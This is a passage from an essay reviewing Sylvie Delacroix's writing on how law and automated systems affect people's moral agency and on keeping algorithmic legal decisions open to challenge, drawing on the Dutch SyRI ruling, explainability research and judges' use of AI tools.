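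Delacroix thinks habit can help law develop, since many laws begin as habits that people keep adjusting to their purposes. In her example, a community habitually calls all the members of a family by one name. People revise the practice when families quarrel or take new forms, then come to expect it of each other, and eventually the state registers names. Law can also loosen habits, as the legalisation of gay marriage did for common ideas of marriage and parenthood, but it can make them rigid too. Delacroix suggests that social security institutions may lead people who would have organised help for poor neighbours to leave it to the state. Some of the civil servants who update the rules may become so bored that they react to cues without thinking.

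The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that legitimate law replaces some of people's own deliberation, because following it leads them to act on good reasons more often than working everything out alone would. On his account, people must also keep checking that the law still deserves this trust. Delacroix worries that fewer and fewer people will do this, especially under rigid institutions that discourage criticism from below.

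The social security example is less convincing than the general point. Public benefits may reduce neighbourly help, but they can also give poor people the time and security to take part in politics, and voters in countries with generous benefits still argue about them. Delacroix explains how law could weaken normative agency but does not establish how often this happens.

### What algorithms add

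Even if law already makes people sheeplike, Delacroix thinks software poses a further danger, which she calls, after the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, the halting of experimentation. People who live under bad laws can demonstrate, campaign or disobey. They can also try out an opinion and drop it. Delacroix thinks this becomes much harder when a system infers people's traits from their recorded behaviour and then selects what they see, because every opinion they try out becomes part of their profile. Users also can't shape the system in the way it shapes them.

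Delacroix imagines a social media user whose friend has been burgled. The platform shows the user crime reports, advertisements for alarms when the user is anxious, right-wing political content and new contacts with similar fears. The user buys an alarm. Three months later, a watchdog finds the advertisements manipulative, and the user can return the alarm for a refund. By then the user has joined a neighbourhood watch, campaigns for random identity checks, dismisses left-leaning news and has no regrets. Delacroix objects that the platform has narrowed what the user is likely to encounter and who the user could still become. Someone who looks only for manipulation will find little left to object to, since the user now endorses the result.

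This argument fits some kinds of legal software better than others. In the benefits office described earlier, a claimant might avoid complaining for fear that the complaint would raise their fraud score. A tool that estimates a courier's chances doesn't affect the courier's daily life in this way. The evidence is mixed even for social media. Delacroix acknowledges that studies of platforms and political polarisation have nuanced findings, and that Black Lives Matter activists used the same platforms to spread recordings of police violence and change how people saw it.

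Inverse reinforcement learning might allow an automated system to keep up with changing values. Instead of being given a goal by programmers, the system infers one from what people do and revises it as their behaviour changes. Delacroix raises several objections to a proposal of this kind by Stuart Russell and colleagues. She argues that people often act against their own ideals, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they think is right. The system will also tend to miss the importance of a lone act of civil disobedience, which is rare by definition.

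Delacroix's remaining objection is that the more successful the system is, the less reason people have to work out for themselves how they should live. The system would then track opinions that had stopped changing because of its own success. Better inference might answer her other objections, but not this one. It is the central point of her 2020 chapter on automated systems and the need for change, where she argued that designers must consider both whether a system can update its goals and how it affects the human processes that produce moral change.

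A system might instead recommend changes its users had not thought of. The philosopher Regina Rini compares such machines to teenagers, whose strange moral choices parents should accept if the teenagers can give intelligible reasons. Delacroix doubts that the machines' reasons would stay intelligible. People find it hard to change their moral views, because giving up a deep habit is painful or disorienting. She is sceptical that machines have habits in this sense. Their views could therefore change in ways that people can't follow.

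### Do people lose the ability?

Delacroix accepts that everyone needs authorities to simplify some decisions, so that people don't have to deliberate about everything. She borrows the phrase "moral holidays" from William James, who allowed them as short rests. She fears that such a holiday might never end because people's "moral muscles" have wasted away.

Whether this would be a loss depends partly on what ethics is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered leaving moral questions to a superintelligence, a machine that might understand right and wrong better than people do. If such questions have final answers and a machine found them, it would be no tragedy if values stopped changing. Delacroix holds that ethics is always a work in progress, and that asking moral questions matters at least as much as the answers. Her argument about law doesn't depend on this view. Even if moral truth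 never changed, companies would keep inventing new ways to employ people, and someone would have to notice that an old rule had become unfair to couriers.

The comparison of moral judgment to a muscle needs evidence. Delacroix presents its loss as a "what if", and people who stop exercising moral judgment might still be able to resume when something shocks them. In the Minnesota experiment described earlier, students who had used AI did better on a later task without it. That counts against the idea that help always weakens the people who receive it, although the study tested legal analysis rather than moral judgment and could not measure the effects of years of reliance.

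The Pakistani judges who left much of their reasoning to JudgeGPT are closer to what Delacroix fears. But training made the habit less common, so the judges could still do the work themselves. To find out whether judges lose that ability after longer use, researchers would have to follow them for years, then take the tool away and give them a case where the settled rule produces an injustice that no earlier judgment has mentioned.

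## What would keep automated legal systems open to challenge?

An experienced judge may notice that a settled rule has become unjust, but also needs a way to challenge the software that applies it. In *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, Delacroix (2022) asks whether people who can challenge such software today will still be able to in five or ten years. A system is diachronically interpretable if people can still interpret it then. She starts from the truism that interpretation needs an object that can be interpreted and a subject able to interpret it, both of which can deteriorate over time.

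People want interpretable systems for two reasons. They want to know whether a model that was accurate on its training data will also be accurate on new cases (generalisability), and they want to be able to challenge a system or its decisions effectively (contestability).

Suppose the benefits office trained its fraud model when few people in the district had irregular pay, and many of those who did were hiding earnings. Five years later, delivery companies employ a third of the district and pay by the job. An engineer can still correctly report that irregular pay raises the score, but irregular pay no longer has much to do with fraud. Delacroix warns that techniques for explaining models can keep people from noticing this problem, because what a system has learned may become useless within a year as the people it assesses change.

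The office could retrain the model every month, but Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that users may not understand why the same input gives a different output after an update. A caseworker who has spent two years learning which warnings to distrust would have to learn this again.

Contestability depends more on the people subject to an automated legal system than on the system's transparency. In COHUBICOL's *Interview with Sylvie Delacroix on her contribution to our 2020 Philosophers’ Seminar* (2020), Delacroix connects contestability to her fear that people will lose their normative agency. Publishing every line of a town's fraud-detection model would achieve little if nobody there still asked what ought to count as fraud.

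### What one person can do with an explanation

Suppose the office stops a claimant's payment and explains that it would have continued if the claimant had not recently moved house. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) concludes that this kind of explanation, which computer scientists call counterfactual, does not give the claimant grounds to overturn the decision. Even if the claimant is right that moving house should make no difference, that proves only that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases, and the mistake may be about the hypothetical claimant who did not move. The paper proves comparable limits for two other standard methods, one that estimates how far each fact pushed the score up or down and another that finds a set of facts that was enough to produce the result.

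Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that work better. The claimant can show that the office recorded something wrongly and that the correct entry would reverse the decision. The claimant can also produce a relevant fact that the system never considered, such as a letter from the employer. The third kind, predictive multiplicity, comes from the model itself. Engineers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have produced an equally good model that disagrees about some people. If 60 of 100 such models flag the claimant and 40 do not, at least 40 of them are wrong, whichever answer is right. Unless the office has a reason to prefer its own model, the chance that it has misjudged the recorded facts is at least about 40 percent, the smaller of the two shares. Freiesleben and colleagues want decision makers to tell people this figure,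 and argue that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives individuals some rights to all three kinds of evidence.

These rights would help the claimant a great deal, but the definition deliberately excludes challenges to the decision maker's own norms. The claimant could argue that the office failed to follow its chosen meaning of fraud or level of risk, but could not challenge those choices themselves. Delacroix wants people to remain able to question both.

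Over six years, 400 claimants with irregular pay could each receive an explanation, correct their records and get their money back without anyone learning that the office treats such workers as suspects. An explanation of one claimant's case doesn't show the pattern across claimants or how the rule has changed since it was adopted. People would need that information to argue that irregular pay should not count against a claimant at all. By contrast, even the couriers who lost in court left judgments that lawyers for later couriers could read.

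### SyRI in court

The people SyRI flagged did not even get an individual explanation. The Hague District Court (2020) found that the Dutch legislation allowed officials to link 17 categories of data and did not require them to tell people that the system had used their data or issued a report on them. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, and people could ask for access to the register of reports. A report could stay in the register for two years, and prosecutors and police could learn of it on request.

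During the case, the government explained that the system gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely ones, and compared the total with a cut-off. It would not disclose the indicators, because citizens might then adjust their behaviour. One published example was cohabitation fraud, in which two people register at different addresses but live together. A claimant flagged for this might not know it, and could not find out how the system had produced the flag. The Hague District Court said it was hard to see how such a person could mount a defence. In its summary of the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, the court called the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It held that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life.

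The COHUBICOL commentary on Delacroix's work treats SyRI as a case of hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the concepts they need to understand what has happened to them. It concludes that "one cannot contest what one cannot name". It also says that SyRI combined facts that people did not know with facts that nobody could know even in principle. The judgment gives much less support to that second claim. The government described the model as a simple decision tree, which is among the easiest kinds of model to interpret. The court couldn't check that description, but it assumed that officials were not yet using deep learning. Claimants could not interpret the model because the government kept it secret, so publishing the indicators and notifying people would have removed much of the problem without any new technology.

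The lawsuit also shows how people can contest a system they can't see. Civil society groups and two individuals, joined by a trade union federation, challenged the legislation rather than any single report. This supports Delacroix's emphasis on collective challenge. But they won in an ordinary court under a 1950 human rights treaty, without needing any special design features in the system. The drawback was delay, since the court ruled six years after the ministry adopted SyRI.

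### Letting people change the system

Interactive machine learning, one of the remedies in Delacroix's writings, lets users correct a model's outputs while it is still learning and see what difference their corrections make. A caseworker in a benefits office might mark a warning as wrong because the claimant's March pay included arrears. The system would add the corrected case to its data, retrain, and give similar claims a lower score the next day. For Delacroix's purposes, the main advantage is that the caseworker has to keep judging cases and can't treat the model as finished.

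The method leaves several problems unresolved. The caseworker is a user, but the claimant usually isn't, and two caseworkers may correct the same kind of case in opposite directions. A caseworker may also be able to report that a particular claim was honest but have no way to report that the office defines fraud badly. Automation bias could even make the method counterproductive. If a tired caseworker accepts every warning, the system may count each acceptance as confirmation and reinforce its mistakes.

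Delacroix's other remedy, ensemble contestability, addresses some of these gaps. In the slides *Ensemble Contestability*, she defines it as "incentivizing not just individual but collective contestation over time". Designers could pursue this goal in many ways. For example, the benefits office could record the reason for each objection and publish the totals each year. Once 50 claimants had objected to the same indicator, the software would stop using it until a panel of claimants, caseworkers and lawyers decided whether to keep it. The panel could see how past decisions would have changed without the indicator, and a later panel could reopen the question.

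In this invented version, claimants supply the objections and the system responds by suspending a rule. Someone still has to set the threshold at 50, choose the panel and decide whether its rulings bind the office. An office that disliked criticism could set the threshold at 5,000 and still say its system was open to collective challenge.

Some evidence suggests that people want to contest decisions together. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 citizens who had rented out their homes about contesting public authorities' use of AI. The interviewees asked for help from others in making sense of decisions, support in challenging them, and a clear explanation of who was responsible. The interviews show what people would ask for, but not whether they would use it or win more often.

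### Doubt that a percentage cannot express

A language model can make an answer harder to contest by sounding certain. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) takes up Delacroix's complaint that these models often express unwarranted confidence, and adds that a user may then not realise that the question still needs interpreting. The usual remedy is to attach a probability to each answer. In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that this suits epistemic uncertainty, which better information could in principle remove, but misrepresents hermeneutic uncertainty, which remains however much data anyone gathers because a situation can legitimately be interpreted in several ways.

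In the case of the courier with a van, a court may not know whether the company fined drivers for refusing shifts, but the company's records would settle that. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, judges may still disagree about whether a person who owns the van and cannot refuse work is an "employee". If a model reports a 60 percent probability that the courier is an employee, the judge can't tell whether the number reflects doubt about the facts or about the meaning of the word. The number makes the classification look like a hidden fact, but the judge has to decide what "employee" should cover and give reasons.

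If the percentage is a forecast that 60 percent of judges would find for the courier, it helps the courier decide whether to sue but gives the judge no reason to prefer either reading. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, make a related criticism of judges who use language models to find the ordinary meaning of a legal text. Supporters hope this will make rulings more objective, but Pruss and Allen argue that finding the ordinary meaning still requires discretionary choices.

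*Beyond Quantification* takes its detailed examples from medicine and teaching. In one, a doctor sees a patient who visits often with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. Software can estimate the likelihood of an infection, but the doctor can't decide from a percentage whether to ask about abuse or what to write in the record, given the risks of disclosure. The paper suggests that the software could instead recommend more time for the patient's account. For a teacher marking an essay on religious themes, it proposes a "contestability indicator" that would separate technical errors from feedback that rests on a disputed cultural interpretation.

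Delacroix and colleagues want professional communities to decide how such messages work, through a process they call participatory refinement. A team of doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on when the software should raise a concern about domestic violence and in what words, then revise both as they gained experience. The software would collect the group's changes, track how different wordings worked and help the group compare them. Unlike active learning, in which a system uses its own uncertainty to improve its accuracy, participatory refinement may leave the accuracy unchanged and give the profession a new category of doubt.

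The paper does not settle how a divided group reaches a decision, or who may join it. The medical group includes patient advocates, but the education group consists of teachers and subject experts, without pupils or parents. If a legal group included only judges, the people who make decisions would also determine how much doubt the software expresses about those decisions.

In 2025 Delacroix extended these ideas to judges and citizens. Her paper on judges, *Moral Perception and Uncertainty Expression in LLM-Augmented Judicial Practice*, connects how language models express doubt with moral perception, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation. Van Grunsven (2026) is also interested in moral perception, and worries in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* that automated judging will stop law from helping people improve theirs.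 For citizens, Delacroix (2025) proposes in *Designing with Uncertainty* that language model interfaces serve as "transitional conversational spaces", where people could explore a tentative thought before defending it in public. A worker who felt vaguely that the shift fines were unfair could try to say why before joining a campaign or consulting a lawyer.

In an article for King's College London, Delacroix makes two more practical proposals for medicine, law and teaching. "Tinkerability" means that a professional community can experiment with a system's settings, including how it communicates uncertainty. "Co-evolutionary development" means repeatedly revising the system and the professional practice together, so that neither simply has to fit the other. She illustrates the need for them with a real doctor, whom she calls Emily, who felt uneasy about a consultation and talked it through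 with ChatGPT on the way home. Emily worked out what was bothering her and felt more confident. Delacroix counts this as a success, but we can't tell from the story whether Emily had overlooked something, and so whether her confidence was justified.

### Judges' present use of AI

Judges in England and Wales have had access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation (Sargeant, 2026). In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first there to confirm using Copilot in a reported decision. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents but evaluated the case without it. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, has described other uses, including transcribing hearings, searching emails, finding inconsistencies in draft judgments, and finding combinations of details that might identify someone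 in an anonymised judgment.

Most of these uses leave interpretation to the judge, though a summary can omit a detail that would have changed the judge's mind. Twelve UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court, discussed such risks in focus groups that Solovey, Flanagan and Chen describe in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*. One judge said people come across things that don't fit when they browse the original documents, and might stop finding them if they relied on AI. Another worried that junior judges who generate model answers would never acquire the skills to criticise them. The judges also valued disagreement on appeal panels, and one presumed there would be "no point" in having several AI judges, since an algorithm would probably follow a single line of reasoning.

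These remarks fit Delacroix's account closely, but the same judges also wanted to save time. One was certain that AI could save 10 percent of their time by summarising the paperwork and suggesting the right answer. A judge who had to examine several interpretations and record objections for a committee would lose some of that saving. Delacroix and colleagues admit that organisations usually buy AI to save time and that participatory refinement takes time. They argue that this time is "essential infrastructure" because medicine, education and judging depend on continual questioning of their own foundations. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't explain where the hours would come from. Attorneys as busy as those in Los Angeles could not take part without extra staff.

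A small group could set most of the requirements for keeping automated legal systems open to challenge, on everyone else's behalf. The judiciary in England and Wales already issues guidance on AI, which it updated in October 2025, so the judges responsible could also specify how a tool should present a disputed legal interpretation. The group would need to include litigants and their advisers, since they have the most reason to object.

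The group would also need the supplier's cooperation. Sargeant reports that British justice bodies mostly use general-purpose commercial models, whose weights, training data and architecture outsiders can't inspect. Delacroix wants professionals to influence these designs now, because she expects commercial incentives to settle them before regulation arrives. But a supplier can ignore a committee's advice more easily than a legal requirement, and only a court ruling stopped SyRI. As buyers, courts could refuse to sign contracts unless they get control over how a system expresses uncertainty and advance notice of updates.

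*Beyond Quantification* sets out research priorities and does not report a working system. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or development and found public evaluations for only a small minority. No evaluation of a British deployment tested whether human oversight works, and no study examined how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. If researchers have not yet measured whether one judge catches a tool's mistakes, they are far from measuring whether a community can contest the tool's assumptions over ten years.

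One judge in the focus groups suggested giving AI to a random half of judges and comparing how often the two groups' decisions went to appeal. The Pakistani experiment did something similar, and appeals fell slightly. Delacroix's argument makes such a result harder to interpret, because appeals can fall when judges decide better or when losing parties stop objecting. Another judge thought the public might come to accept AI decisions even in the most serious cases after 15 years of seeing them everywhere else.
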